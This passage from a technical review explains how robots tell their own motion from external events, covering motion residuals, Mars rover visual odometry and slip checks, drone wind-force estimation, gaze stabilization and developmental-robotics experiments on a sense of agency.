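Here π⁻¹ turns the pixel p into a direction in space, and multiplying by the measured depth D(p) gives a point. T is the camera's movement between the two pictures, which gives the point's new position relative to the camera, and π projects that position back into the image. The residual is the length of the difference between the observed and the expected flow:

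R(p) = ‖f_opt(p) − f_cam(p)‖

Suppose the camera turns right at 0.5 radians per second while moving right at 1 metre per second. A wall 5 metres away, near the centre of the image, should slide left by 11.7 pixels, with 8.3 from the turn and 3.3 from the sideways movement (the parts are rounded). A person at the same distance slides left by 15 pixels. The wall's residual is zero and the person's is 3.3 pixels, which corresponds to walking left at 1 metre per second.

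If the software wrongly puts the wall at 10 metres, it expects only 8.3 + 1.7 = 10 pixels of image motion. The wall then has a residual of 1.7 pixels, which at the assumed distance also corresponds to walking left at 1 metre per second, so the software can mistake the wall for a pedestrian.

For this reason, Han and colleagues consider the size of the residual insufficient on its own. It varies with an object's speed and distance, and errors in the estimated depth or camera position can produce a residual where nothing has moved. They feed the residual and the depth map into a neural network, then add features from a pretrained image model that help find the edges of objects. On a benchmark of 22 videos, DynOSeg scored 90.1 out of 100 for how well its masks matched the moving objects, just ahead of the next best system at 89.1. In a motorway scene, an earlier system called SegAnyMo marked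 the road as moving, since a fast camera can make the background appear to move more than the objects in front of it. By default, DynOSeg gets its depth and camera positions from software that processes the whole video afterwards, but it can also use estimates made while the robot moves.

*DynEoMT* (2026) does not need depth or camera position. It fits a single smooth pattern of motion to the whole image, subtracts that pattern, and thresholds the remainder. It chooses the pattern from four types, which have between 2 and 12 adjustable numbers. By the motion-field equation, such a pattern can exactly match the image motion produced by a turning camera or a flat scene. But if the camera moves past a lamp post with a distant street behind it, no smooth pattern fits both, and the post may appear to have moved.

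Some moving objects leave almost no residual. The forward-motion term, x Tz/Z, is zero at the centre of the image, so a person there who walks straight towards the camera grows larger but hardly shifts sideways. *Image Frame Dynamic Object Segmentation and Ego Motion Estimation* (2026), which combines a camera with radar, therefore adds a second residual for depth. Slow movement is also hard to detect between two neighbouring pictures, so *Motion Cues from Image-based Point Tracking for LiDAR Scene Flow Estimation* (2026) follows points over many pictures and compares each path with the one that the camera's motion alone would produce. It counts a point as moving only if the gap between the two paths is large enough in at least a set number of pictures.

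To find moving objects, a robot must know how its camera moved, but moving objects distort its estimate of that motion. According to *FLoTS-SLAM* (2026), many systems that map their surroundings while locating themselves detect moving regions and ignore them. Some check whether features fit a single rigid motion across several pictures. Others use a network that recognises people, cars and other things that can move. *Semantic Visual Simultaneous Localization and Mapping* (2025), a survey, notes that recognition alone misses unfamiliar kinds of moving objects. It also discards parked cars, which would be good landmarks, unless the software checks their optical flow as well. Networks designed to find moving objects process several pictures at once, and *FLoTS-SLAM* describes them as too slow for real-time use.

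A robot's own arm also leaves a residual when it reaches into view, because the software predicts only the effects of the camera's movement. Most of this software would mark the arm as a moving object like any other. To recognise the arm as the robot's own, the software would also have to predict the arm's appearance.

Event cameras need a different form of compensation. Each pixel independently sends a signal, called an event, whenever its brightness changes by a set amount, with a delay of well under a millisecond. When the camera is still, only moving things and changes in the light cause events, but when it moves, every edge in the room does. The software can shift each event back along the path predicted from the camera's motion. In the turning example, the image moves at 250 pixels per second, so an event recorded 10 milliseconds after the reference time moves back by 2.5 pixels. Events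 from a still edge then fall on one sharp line, while those from a moving object stay smeared.

### Trains, shadows and blank ground

Passengers in a stationary train sometimes feel that they have started to move when the train next to them pulls out. The same error can occur in visual odometry. Suppose a train passes 5 metres in front of a robot on a platform, moving left at 2 metres per second, and 80 of the 100 features the robot is tracking are on the train. Those 80 features shift by 6.7 pixels per picture, just as they would if the train were still and the robot were moving right at 2 metres per second. That motion gets the most votes, so the software estimates that the robot is moving. Once it subtracts the expected flow, a bench at the same distance has a residual of 6.7 pixels and seems to be the moving object.

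Other sensors can correct this. The wheel encoders show that the wheels are still, and the accelerometer shows that the robot has not sped up. But an accelerometer detects only changes in speed, so it helps less if the software starts while the train is already passing at a steady speed. A robot riding inside the train has the opposite problem, because its camera shows a still carriage while its accelerometer detects the train braking.

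Something similar happened to Opportunity on its 235th Martian day, or sol. Its cameras were facing two small rocks that were far apart, and the software found more usable features on the rover's own shadow, the largest shape in the picture. A shadow travels with the rover, so tracking it makes the rover appear not to have moved. The software followed the shadow as the rover drove forwards, and its visual odometry estimate was wrong. The rover's drivers afterwards had to allow for the shadow when they planned a drive. Maimone and colleagues think that the error would not have occurred if the ground around the shadow had had more texture. In this tracking error, the software treated a signal generated by the rover itself as part of the outside world.

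Software can reject implausible results, and later versions for Spirit and Opportunity let drivers limit how much an update could change the rover's estimated position or orientation. A check against another sensor can reject correct results if that sensor is wrong. Early in Curiosity's mission, the software discarded three correct visual odometry results because they differed from the inertial estimate by more than one degree. Maimone reported that the cause was a wrong setting for the inertial sensor.

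Visual odometry also needs features to track, such as corners, and a blank wall or smooth sand has none. In late 2024, Perseverance crossed 75 metres of ground so uniform that visual odometry failed 34 times, which was 42% of all its failures up to December 2025. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that it had succeeded 99.83% of the time over the whole mission. For the last part of the 75 metres, the operators let the rover continue as long as visual odometry worked at least once every 20 metres. On bare sand, Opportunity's operators pointed the cameras at the rover's own wheel tracks, which were often the only texture available.

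The scale problem from the motion-field equation is easier to solve, because any one length in metres is enough. The robot can get that length from two cameras a known distance apart, as on the Mars rovers, from wheel encoders, or from an accelerometer, as long as the robot speeds up or slows down. With only one camera, the software can recover the shape of the robot's path but not its length.

### Wheel slip on Mars

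The rovers use visual odometry to compare what they were told to do with what happened. If the rover receives a command to drive a certain distance and the images show how far it went, then

slip = 1 − distance moved / distance commanded

A rover that should have moved 40 centimetres but moved only 20 has a slip of 50%. Spirit reached 125% while trying to climb a slope of more than 25 degrees, so it slid back 25 centimetres for every metre it was commanded to drive.

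This comparison became a safety rule after an accident. On sol 446, Opportunity drove into a sand ripple, later named Purgatory, without using visual odometry. Its wheels turned far enough to cover 50 metres while the rover moved 2. Freeing it took weeks. The operators commanded 2 metres of driving at a time and used visual odometry to measure progress, which was often a few millimetres. The slip was between 98.9% and 99.5%. Afterwards, Opportunity drove no more than about 5 metres over sand before checking for slip. For each check, it drove 20 centimetres with visual odometry on and stopped if it had made too little progress.

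*Visual Odometry Thinking While Driving* (Maimone, Patel and colleagues, 2022) reports that Curiosity, which landed in 2012, has no way to measure this kind of slip except visual odometry. The rover used it for 87% of its driving in the first nine years. In slip-check mode, it may drive 19 metres without visual odometry and then use it for the twentieth. Newer software processes the images while the rover drives, which is faster, but the rover may complete two one-metre steps before it detects a large slip. By December 2025, Perseverance's commanded driving totalled more than 42 kilometres, over 99% of it with visual odometry. At one site it slipped by more than 94% on slopes of around 20 degrees, and the science team decided to go elsewhere.

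A rover can also correct for slip as it drives. *Slip-Compensated Path Following for Planetary Exploration Rovers* (Helmick, Roumeliotis and colleagues, 2006) reports field tests of a system that continuously compares the movement estimated from vision and inertial sensors with the movement estimated from the wheels, and steers to compensate for the difference.

The slip check compares a command with its result, but it uses the command only as a distance to cover. Comparing the encoders with the images, as Helmick and colleagues did, would reveal the same slip, because a rover's wheels usually turn as instructed while the ground gives way. The check also runs only during a commanded drive, so it would not detect someone pushing a parked rover. Nor does a high slip value identify its cause. When Spirit's right rear wheel stalled on sol 339, the operators worked out from the rover's pictures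 that a potato-sized stone had become wedged in it.

### Telling wind from thrust

Drones provide a closer match to an efference copy, because some of them use the thrust command itself to predict how they should move. In *HDVIO2.0*, the acceleration of a drone is

v̇ = R (f_t + f_res + f_e) + g

where f_t is the thrust, f_res covers aerodynamic drag and errors in the thrust model, f_e is any outside force, and g is gravity. All forces are per kilogram of the drone's mass, and R converts from the drone's axes to those of the room. An accelerometer measures every force on the drone except gravity, so

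f_e = accelerometer reading − f_t − f_res

Suppose a one-kilogram drone is hovering with 9.8 newtons of thrust when a gust pushes it sideways with 1 newton. Before the drone tilts to resist, its accelerometer reads 9.8 m/s² upwards and 1 m/s² sideways. The thrust explains only the upward reading, so the software attributes the sideways force to the wind. In practice, the accelerometer's readings are noisy and biased, so the software estimates the drone's movement, the bias and the outside force together by minimizing one sum of weighted errors from the images, the inertial sensor and the thrust model.

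Nisar and colleagues introduced this combination in VIMO and improved accuracy by up to 30% without extra computation. But they modelled the outside force as random, with an average of zero. If a drone carries a parcel, the force on it is steady, and the software can mistake part of that force for accelerometer bias, which distorts both the force and the motion estimates. In *VID-Fusion* (2020), Ding, Yang and colleagues instead centred the expected force on the average difference between the accelerometer readings and the thrust. In the tests in *The Visual-Inertial-Dynamical Multirotor Dataset* (2021), VIMO failed to estimate the force of a fixed load, and both systems could barely follow the changing pull of an elastic rope.

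A drone flying at 8 metres per second through still air experiences the same drag as one hovering in a wind of 8 metres per second. The drone's own flight causes the first drag and the wind causes the second, but VIMO treats both as external force. In *HDVIO*, Cioffi, Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza (2023) trained a neural network to predict the part of this force that the drone itself causes. The network receives only recent thrust and gyroscope readings, because the system still has to estimate the drone's speed. It learns from flights without outside forces, so the forces it learns to predict must come from the drone or from errors in the thrust model. The 2025 version adds a second network for the drone's rotation.

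To test this version, Cioffi and colleagues flew a drone through the wind from three industrial fans, with gusts of up to 25 kilometres per hour. On some flights they attached a board that more than doubled the drag in one direction. To find the true wind force, they used a map of measured wind speeds to calculate the force with the fans on, then subtracted the force with them off. The table gives the average error of the estimated force in newtons.

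| Flight path | VIMO | VID-Fusion | HDVIO2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Circle, with board | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Figure of eight | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Figure of eight, with board | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.39 |

The position estimates improved less, because the room had plenty of texture and ordinary visual-inertial odometry was already accurate to between 6 and 38 centimetres. On three of the four flights, VIMO located the drone less accurately than the same system without a thrust model, so adding the command can reduce accuracy if the model of outside forces is wrong. The benefit was greatest in fast flight without wind, where blurred pictures made tracking difficult. At 8 metres per second, HDVIO2.0 reduced the position error from the 1.79 metres of visual-inertial odometry to 0.77 metres.

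The drone in the wind tests had no sensors for rotor speed, so the software used the thrust commands from the flight controller. The fast flights and the tests with the rope and the load came from public datasets, and there the software calculated thrust from measured rotor speeds. Only the thrust commands are an efference copy, but both inputs describe what the motors contribute, and either is enough to pass the pushed-robot test. If someone switched off the rotors and carried the drone along its usual path, visual-inertial odometry alone would produce much the same path as before. When the calculation includes thrust, it predicts that the drone will fall, and because the drone doesn't fall, the software attributes the upward force to something outside. The momentum residual in robot arms follows the same logic.

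The two inputs give different results when a motor malfunctions. If the controller commands 10 newtons and a failing motor reduces the thrust to 8, software that uses the command estimates that an outside force of 2 newtons is pushing the drone down. Software that measures rotor speed detects no outside force if the only fault is that the rotor turns too slowly. If a blade has chipped and the rotor still turns at the right speed, both detect a downward force. Cioffi and colleagues acknowledge that their system treats such wear as an external force, and suggest training the network to recognise it as a change in the drone itself.

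## Keeping the view steady while the robot moves

In the examples so far, software corrected a sensor's reading after the robot's movement had disturbed it. With a camera, the robot can also prevent most of the disturbance by turning the camera to the left while its head turns to the right. Animals do the same with their eyes, and engineers call it gaze stabilization.

Dean, Porrill and Stone (2002), in *Decorrelation control by the cerebellum achieves oculomotor plant compensation*, describe both approaches with the same subtraction that the whisker filter makes. If u is the signal of interest, n the unwanted part and n̂ the system's estimate of it, what remains is

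û = u + n − n̂

Noise cancelling subtracts n̂ from the reading in software, whereas gaze stabilization applies n̂ as a camera movement, so the subtraction happens before the sensor records anything. If the head turns right at 30 degrees per second and the camera turns left within the head at 29, a still wall slides across the image at only 1 degree per second.

This matters because software cannot fully recover what the camera did not record. If the head turns at 100 degrees per second and the shutter stays open for 10 milliseconds, every point smears across 1 degree, or 10 pixels for the head camera in the first section. A turn can also move the object of interest out of view.

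### Why feedback alone is too slow

A robot can steady its view by watching the image and turning the camera back whenever the image slides, but this correction comes late. If the head suddenly starts turning at 100 degrees per second and the correction begins 50 milliseconds later, the camera is already 100 × 0.05 = 5 degrees off, which is 50 pixels at 10 pixels per degree. Turning the camera at the right speed from then on stops the error from growing but does not remove it, and each change in the head's speed adds a new error.

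A hand waving in front of the face looks blurred, but a still hand looks sharp when the head shakes at a similar rate. Shibata and Schaal (2001), in *Biomimetic Gaze Stabilization based on Feedback-Error-Learning with Nonparametric Regression Networks*, explain this by the different speeds of two reflexes. The inner ear's signal about head rotation is available within 15 to 30 milliseconds, while the reflex that responds to sliding of the image takes 80 to 100. At 100 degrees per second, the shorter delay causes an error of 1.5 to 3 degrees and the longer one an error of 8 to 10.

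### Two reflexes and their control laws

The faster reflex is the vestibulo-ocular reflex, which turns the eyes against the rotation that the inner ear senses. On a robot, a gyroscope in the head replaces the inner ear. Habra, Grotz and colleagues (2017), in *Multimodal Gaze Stabilization of a Humanoid Robot based on Reafferences*, give its control law as

eye velocity = −k₁ × head velocity

The slower one is the optokinetic reflex, the same response that made the fly with the rotated head circle. It turns the eyes in the direction in which the image is sliding:

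eye velocity = k₂ × slip of the image

In both laws the gain k should be close to 1. Habra and colleagues set k₁ to 1 and k₂ to 0.8.

The first law does not use the remaining image slip to correct the eye's speed. With a gain of 0.9 and a head turning at 100 degrees per second, the image slides at 10 degrees per second for as long as the turn lasts. The second law does use the slip, but it needs some slip to keep the eye moving. If the head turns steadily at 90 degrees per second and k₂ is 0.8, the eye settles at 40 degrees per second, because the remaining slip is 50 and 0.8 × 50 = 40. Raising k₂ reduces the slip, but with a pure delay in the loop, a gain above 1 makes each correction overshoot by more than the last. A controller that adds each correction to the eye's current speed can remove the remaining slip over time, but it still reacts late.

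Animals combine the two reflexes. The inner ear's signal fades when the head keeps turning at a constant speed, and the slower reflex then takes over. It can also follow an object that moves while the head is still, which the inner ear cannot detect. Robots have a third source of information, the commands to their own joints, which earlier work on robot gaze had mostly neglected.

### Commands against a gyroscope on the iCub

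In *Gaze Stabilization for Humanoid Robots*, Roncone, Pattacini and colleagues (2014) compared motor commands with gyroscope readings as signals for steadying the gaze of the humanoid robot iCub, whose upper body has three joints each in the torso, neck and eyes. Their software tries to hold still the point where the two cameras' lines of sight meet, called the fixation point.

1. The software estimates how the fixation point is moving. The command version takes the velocities it is sending to the joints, q̇, and multiplies them by a matrix J (the Jacobian), which contains how far each joint moves the fixation point: (v, ω) = J q̇. Here v is the point's velocity through space and ω its rotation.
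2. The gyroscope version instead takes ω directly from the sensor and calculates v = ω × r, where r is the line from the sensor to the fixation point.
3. In both versions, the neck turns to cancel ω and the eyes turn to cancel v. The software finds the necessary joint velocities by inverting the matrices for the neck and the eyes.

The researchers had the torso turn, bend and tilt at 20 degrees per second and measured how fast the camera image moved on average. Stabilization reduced this speed by 68.1% on average. The command version did 23.1% better than the gyroscope version, which Roncone and colleagues attribute to commands being available before the movement. The command version may also have done better because it calculated the part of v that comes from the head travelling sideways, which the gyroscope version missed because a gyroscope measures only rotation.

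Using the neck as well as the eyes improved the results by 24.4%. The iCub's eyes cannot roll, so when the torso tilted sideways and only the eyes compensated, the image moved more than with no stabilization.

In a second experiment, the researchers switched off the motors and shook the torso by hand. Without motor commands, the command version could not work, so they ran only the gyroscope version, which reduced the image motion by 78%. They treat this figure as a rough check because shaking by hand can't be repeated exactly. They ran the two versions separately and left combining them for later work.

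### Why the corrections cannot simply be added

When the head turns right at 10 degrees per second, a controller that uses the robot's joint movements turns the eyes left at 10, and so does the gyroscope reflex. If the software adds the two corrections, the eyes turn left at 20 and the image slides the other way. The optokinetic reflex would also pull the eyes back whenever the robot looked to one side on purpose, the problem von Holst and Mittelstaedt studied in animals.

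Habra and colleagues applied their method to the humanoid robot ARMAR-III. A forward model predicts the gyroscope and camera readings that the robot's own joint movements should produce. The software subtracts these predictions from the actual readings and passes only the differences to the two reflexes. The camera prediction uses the motion-field equation, which requires the distance to the target.

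The tests covered three causes of image motion. In the first, the robot turned its hip back and forth. In the second, its wheeled base turned it without sending a signal to the gaze controller, to imitate an outside push. In the third, the robot stayed still while a chessboard pattern moved on a television. The joint-based controller did best when the robot turned its hip but could not correct for the other two causes. The gyroscope reflex did best when the base turned, and only the optokinetic reflex could follow the chessboard. The combined system performed about as well as the best single method in each case, without any tuning between tests. Adding or averaging the three corrections did worse than the combined system.

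The forward model uses joint encoder readings instead of motor commands. Habra and colleagues explain that a model based on commands would require them to control every joint by velocity, and that the encoder readings were accurate and had almost no delay.

### Learning the gain from the robot's own errors

The correct command for the eye depends on the motors, the lens, the pull of the camera cables and the distance to the target. Engineers can measure all this, but the values change as the robot wears. A learning rule could adjust the command whenever the image slips. However, the slip shows how far the eye missed, not which motor command would have been correct.

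Feedback-error learning, a method that Mitsuo Kawato proposed as a model of the cerebellum, solves this with a second, crude controller. The crude controller turns the slip into a corrective command c, and the learning controller uses c as a stand-in for its own error. In the simplest form,

new b = b + μ × x × c

where x is the input (here the head's speed), b its weight and μ the learning rate. Suppose the correct weight is 1 and the current weight is 0.6. The head turns at 10 degrees per second, the eye at 6, and the slip is 4. If the crude controller responds with half the slip, c is 2, and with μ at 0.01 the weight rises to 0.6 + 0.01 × 10 × 2 = 0.8. In the next round the slip is 2, c is 1, and the weight becomes 0.9. As the weight nears 1, the crude controller has less and less to correct and the learning stops.

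Shibata and Schaal tested a faster version on one camera of a humanoid robot, with a learning method that sets its own step size. The visual signal arrived more than 30 milliseconds late, so the rule was matching each error with the wrong head movement. They corrected this with an eligibility trace, which delays and smooths a copy of the input so that it lines up with the error it caused. Without the trace, the slip did not fall when the head moved at a mixture of 0.6, 2 and 3 hertz. With it, the robot stabilized its view well after about 10 seconds of learning and very well after 30 to 40. In a further test, with a textured board half a metre away, a nonlinear learner ended with about 0.03 radians of slip, the limit of the vision system's resolution. This was almost half the slip of a linear learner.

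Decorrelation control does without the crude controller's help. Dean and colleagues simulated an adaptive filter that receives a copy of the eye-movement command at 100 different delays, covering two seconds. Each delayed copy m_j has a weight, which changes by

change in w_j = −β × average of (m_j × û)

where û is the slip and β the learning rate. If past commands still predict the slip, the filter keeps adjusting until they no longer do. Wilson and colleagues point out that this rule is equivalent to least mean squares, which the whisker filter uses. In gaze control, however, the filter's output has to pass through the mechanics of the eye before it affects the image, and the rule is not certain to work in every such arrangement.

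In the simulation, the filter had to compensate for the springiness of the eye. Muscle and tissue pull the eye back towards the centre, so holding it to one side requires a continuous command. Before training, the simulated eye drifted back within a second or two. After 1,000 training runs of five seconds each, little slip remained. The filter learned almost as well when it received only the direction of the slip, not its size.

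When Dean and colleagues delayed the slip signal by 100 milliseconds, head movements faster than about 2.5 hertz could make the learning unstable. At that frequency, 100 milliseconds is a quarter of a cycle. For faster movements, the late slip correlates with the command in the wrong direction, so the learning rule pushes the weight away from the correct value. An eligibility trace solved this problem too.

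Dean and colleagues see it as an advantage that their circuit needs no model of the eye to turn slip into a motor error, but their evidence comes from simulation, whereas Shibata and Schaal used a real robot. Wilson and colleagues later used the same circuit on a real robot, Bellabot, to control its whiskers rather than its gaze. A fixed controller, deliberately set too weak, gave each whisker a rough command, and the adaptive filter refined it.

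Like the whisker filter, both rules can be misled by signals that correlate with the robot's own movement. If a robot learns in front of a screen that turns with its head at half the speed, the best weight is 0.5, and ordinary walls will afterwards appear to slide at half the head's speed. In biology, the gain of the vestibulo-ocular reflex similarly changes when experimenters use magnifying spectacles or rotating screens, until the image is steady again.

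### Gimbals and electronic stabilization

A gimbal is a motorised mount that turns the camera against the movement of the body, usually guided by a gyroscope. It works like the vestibulo-ocular reflex but adds weight and moving parts. Electronic stabilization instead shifts or rotates each picture after the camera has taken it, so any blur remains and the software has to crop the edges.

A common version works from recorded video. The software estimates the camera's path from the images, smooths it, and moves each picture from the actual path to the smooth one. *MimicDreamer* (2025) applies this to videos from head-mounted cameras to make them more useful for training robots. It writes the correction as W = H̃H⁻¹, where H is the camera's actual position on the path and H̃ is the smoothed one. If a shaking camera's path alternates between 0 and 8 pixels, the smoothed path stays near 4, and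 the software shifts each picture by about 4 pixels one way or the other.

A moving robot has to stabilize its video as it arrives, without using later frames. *Artificial Microsaccade Compensation* (Burner, de Croon and Aloimonos, 2025) describes software that does this for a flapping-wing robot that shakes 12 to 20 times a second. For each frame, the software searches for the rotation that makes the frame match the earlier view most closely in brightness. It displays the scene from a fixed direction until the robot has turned too far, then jumps to a new direction, much as human eyes do. This cut the measured image motion from about 1.1 pixels per frame to between 0.1 and 0.23. The software ran at 77 frames a second on a laptop, at low resolution.

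The robot also carried an inertial sensor, but it was of no use for steadying the video in flight. It measured rotation speeds of around 300 degrees per second, while the estimate from the images was about 100. The two estimates agreed almost perfectly when a person moved the robot smoothly by hand. In flight, the image-based estimate was probably more accurate, because rotating the images by that estimate steadied the video.

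*SPOT* (Fang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses an inertial sensor attached to the stereo camera of a humanoid that a person steers through a headset. The software calculates how far the camera has rotated since the start and turns the displayed scene by the same amount in the opposite direction. When operators had to walk the robot to a light switch behind it, they took 0.39 seconds to reorient themselves after the turn, compared with 1.52 seconds with a conventional first-person view. The new display was also wider and let operators look around freely, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the stabilization.

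### Walking robots

Walking shakes a camera at every step, and many humanoids, including the Unitree G1, have no neck to compensate with. *HALOMI* (2026) gives the G1 a three-joint neck with its own controller, because without one a small change in head direction could require large movements of the torso or legs and upset the robot's balance. *DemoHLM* (2025) turns the camera on a two-joint head in proportion to the target's distance from the centre of the image.

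In *Hold My Beer*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a G1 to steady its hand instead, which can hold a full cup or a camera. One neural network controls the legs and waist 50 times a second, and another controls the arms 100 times a second. In training, the arm network is penalized when the hand accelerates or tilts and gets extra reward when the acceleration is close to zero. The leg network is rewarded separately for walking well, because a single network trained on both goals tended to give up one for the other.

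With the manufacturer's controller, the G1's hand accelerated at about 5 metres per second squared while the robot stepped in place, more than ten times the human level. The trained robot kept its hand's acceleration below 2 in a range of movements. In simulation, the researchers pushed the robot in a random direction every second, and the hand's peak acceleration was 18.8, compared with 25.0 and 29.6 for two other learning methods. Video from the hand-held camera was visibly steadier while the robot turned. Li and colleagues acknowledge that people still keep their hands steadier than the robot does.

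Mechanical steadying has limits on four-legged robots too. *3DGSNav* (2026) reports that a camera mounted on a robot's arm still took blurred pictures, even though the arm moved to keep it steady. *LOVON* (2025) handles blur in software, which measures how much fine detail each picture contains and replaces any picture below a threshold with the last clear one. The robot therefore works from a slightly old view while it shakes.

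### Near objects and slow motors

A robot that moves sideways at 0.2 metres per second has to turn its camera at 23 degrees per second to keep an object half a metre away still in the image, but only at 2.3 degrees per second for one 5 metres away, so no single camera rotation keeps both still. A gyroscope does not measure the sideways movement, and correcting the image only for rotation cannot remove its effect.

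Turning the head causes a smaller version of the problem, because the cameras are off the neck's axis and so change position slightly with every turn. In Shibata and Schaal's test with the board half a metre away, a 14-degree head turn required an eye movement that differed by about 3 degrees from a simple counter-rotation.

Motors also have a top speed. Yang, Choi and Choi (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Sliding Mode Control for Robust Vision Stabilization*, express this as the ratio

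β = speed of the disturbance / top speed of the camera mount

When β is above 1, the mount cannot keep up. If the mount can turn at most 100 degrees per second and the robot's body swings at 150, the camera falls behind by 50 degrees per second, or 10 degrees in a fifth of a second.

Yang and colleagues simulated a camera following a jumping target and compared a simple proportional controller with sliding mode control, a method designed to withstand disturbances of bounded size. They measured the error that each controller exceeded only 1% of the time. With no limit on motor speed, this error was 5.85 degrees smaller for the proportional controller. With a limit of 20 degrees per second, it was 1.91 degrees smaller for sliding mode control, and at 100 degrees per second neither was clearly better. Sliding mode control therefore helped only when the motor was too slow for the task, which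 did not happen in any of the camera movements they recorded.

### Turning the torso by hand

The gyroscope and the command give opposite results in the pushed-robot test. The table shows how a turn of the torso affects the view when the cameras are set to compensate for it.

| What happens to the torso | Gyroscope | Motor command | Slip of the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its motors turn it | Steady | Steady | Steady after a delay |
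| Someone turns it with the motors off | Steady | Slides | Steady after a delay |
| The motors get the command, but the torso is jammed | Steady | Slides, because the cameras turn anyway | Steady |

The middle row is Roncone and colleagues' experiment with the hand-shaken torso. The slip that the command version leaves in that experiment is evidence of an outside cause, as with the turning head in the first section. Dean and colleagues make the general point that any slip left after the eye compensates is an estimate of what the controller could not predict. A gyroscope-based stabilizer removes this slip from the image, and the evidence with it.

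The network that steadies the G1's hand receives both its own recent commands and the measured rotation of the body. The arm corrected most strongly during pushes and when a foot hit the ground, so the network responds to measured movement. Finding out whether it also anticipates the robot's own steps would require training it without its past commands.

ARMAR-III keeps its view steady whether its base or its hip is turning, but the residual, the difference between the rotation its gyroscope measures and the rotation its forward model predicts, differs between the two cases. When the base turns, the joints are still, so the model predicts no rotation and the residual is large. When the robot turns its own hip, the prediction matches the measurement and the residual is close to zero. But the forward model reads joint encoders, so if someone turned the hip by hand with the motors off, the prediction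 would match again and the software would treat the push as the robot's own movement. The residual therefore distinguishes movement at the robot's joints from movement of the whole robot, but it can't show whether the motors or a person moved a joint. In the published design, the residual is used only to move the eyes.

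## Robots built to recognise their own actions by prediction

Developmental roboticists, who model robot learning on how infants learn, have used residuals like ARMAR-III's to tell a robot's own actions from other events. Some present this as a step towards a sense of agency.

Much of this work comes from Guido Schillaci, Verena Hafner and colleagues at Humboldt University in Berlin. Schillaci, Hafner and Bruno Lara describe the approach in their 2016 review, *Exploration Behaviors, Body Representations, and Simulation Processes for the Development of Cognition*. The robot first makes random movements, called motor babbling, and records its sensor readings. Its software then learns a forward model from these recordings. The three researchers argue that running such models internally could support skills like imitation and telling self from other. In earlier work from the group, a humanoid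 used its learned models to distinguish its own arm movements from those of another robot and of a person.

### Recognising its own motor noise

Schillaci, Ritter, Hafner and Lara applied the approach to sound in *Body representations for robot ego-noise modelling and prediction* (2016). Their robot moved about and learned to predict its ego-noise from joint and motor data. The software reduced the predicted noise, much as template subtraction does, and measured the difference between the predicted sound and the sound at the microphones. This difference was smaller when the motor data matched the sound. The researchers presented the result as a step towards a sense of agency in artificial agents.

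Suppose the robot swings its elbow. The model predicts a strength of 4 in some frequency band and the microphone reads 4.5, so the error is 0.5. If the robot instead stands still while an identical robot beside it makes the same swing, a model that has learned the sound of standing still predicts 0. The microphone again reads 4.5, so the error is 4.5. A separator that has learned only sound patterns would treat the two swings alike.

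In *A match does not make a sense* (2019), Zaadnoordijk, Besold and Hunnius write that the group's system classifies signals as self-produced or external, filters out the self-produced ones and treats the external ones as more salient. They object that a match between predicted and actual signals is not enough for a sense of agency.

In *How do I sound like?* (2016), Pico, Schillaci and colleagues used a two-wheeled robot. The group's later review, *Prerequisites for an Artificial Self* (2020), describes two experiments. In one, the researchers trained several forward models, each on a different pattern of motor commands, and gave them all the same motor sequence. The robot identified the pattern by choosing the model that predicted the noise with the smallest error.

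In the other experiment, the robot learned a single model by babbling on a flat floor. It then drove back and forth across the arena, first on the flat floor and later with a ramp in the middle. The prediction error rose whenever the robot was on the ramp. The sound still came from the robot's own motors, so a rule that attributed every large error to somebody else's sound would have been wrong. The error did show that something about the world had changed, as wheel slip did for the Mars rovers.

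Pico, Schillaci and colleagues also reversed the calculation, estimating motor commands from noise. In *On robots imitating movements through motor noise prediction* (2017), they used a loudspeaker to play the noise of a motor sequence to a robot. Its software compressed the sound into a small set of features and estimated which commands would produce it. The estimates were similar to the commands that had produced the original noise. Because this kind of software finds a command for a sound regardless of what made it, it needs a record of the robot's own commands to work out whether the robot was the source.

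### Predicting the sight of its own arm

Bechtle, Schillaci and Hafner (2016) did the same for vision in *On the sense of agency and of object permanence in robots*, using a simulated humanoid that moved two joints. The software divided the camera image into a grid of 20 by 20 cells and predicted how many pixels would change in each by looking up similar movements in its memory, much as Ince's software looks up noise templates. The prediction errors helped distinguish the robot's own movements from those of others.

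Work on a real robot followed in 2018, when Lang, Schillaci and Hafner had a NAO humanoid move four joints of its left arm in front of a plain blue screen (*A Deep Convolutional Neural Network Model for Sense of Agency and Object Permanence in Robots*).

1. The robot carried out 500 random arm movements with its head turned slightly towards the arm. The camera took 30 pictures a second, which gave 23,945 examples, or about 13 minutes of movement.
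2. A neural network learned to turn eight numbers into a picture. Four were the joint angles at the previous picture, and four were the changes in those angles since then. The output was a greyscale image of 128 by 128 pixels showing what the camera should now see.
3. For the test, the robot made a new random movement twice. Once, nothing else in view moved. The other time, something else did, such as a person's hand.
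4. The software subtracted the predicted picture from the real one and averaged the size of the difference over all pixels.

Lang and colleagues repeated the test with 20 movements. The error was larger in all 20 trials when something else moved, and the average rose from about 15 to about 27. The difference was statistically significant in 18 trials. In the other two, the robot's arm was so close to the camera that it hid the outside movement in more than half of the pictures. The difference in these two trials became significant when the researchers counted only the pictures that showed the outside movement.

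The significance tests probably overstate the certainty, because they count every picture as a separate observation and neighbouring pictures in a video are nearly identical. A robot using a fixed threshold of 20.8 would sort 39 of the 40 recordings correctly by their average error. But this threshold comes from the same data, and the margin is thin, since the nearest recordings on either side average 20.75 and 20.85. In one trial, the robot's own movement alone produced an average error of 27, higher than in nine of the recordings with outside movement.

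The error also depends on more than movement. The network predicts the whole picture, including the blue screen, so a vase left in view would raise the error even if it stood still, though the experiment didn't test this. The experiment shows that the error rises when the view contains something besides the robot's arm and the familiar background, which will often but not always be another person.

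### Seeing behind the arm

Lang and colleagues used a second network to remove the arm from the picture. They trained it on 200 movements, using images that showed the arm in white and everything else in black, so it learned to predict which pixels the arm would cover. They then placed a round object such as a red ball in front of the screen and chose movements that took the arm across it.

One version of the software replaced the pixels covered by the arm with pixels from a picture taken earlier without the arm. The other used a background image that it updated continually wherever the arm was not in the way. A standard circle detector found the ball in 28% of the original pictures, 80% of those filled from the earlier picture, and 76% of those filled from the updated background. The detector caused some of the misses, and predictions that put the arm in slightly the wrong place probably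 caused others.

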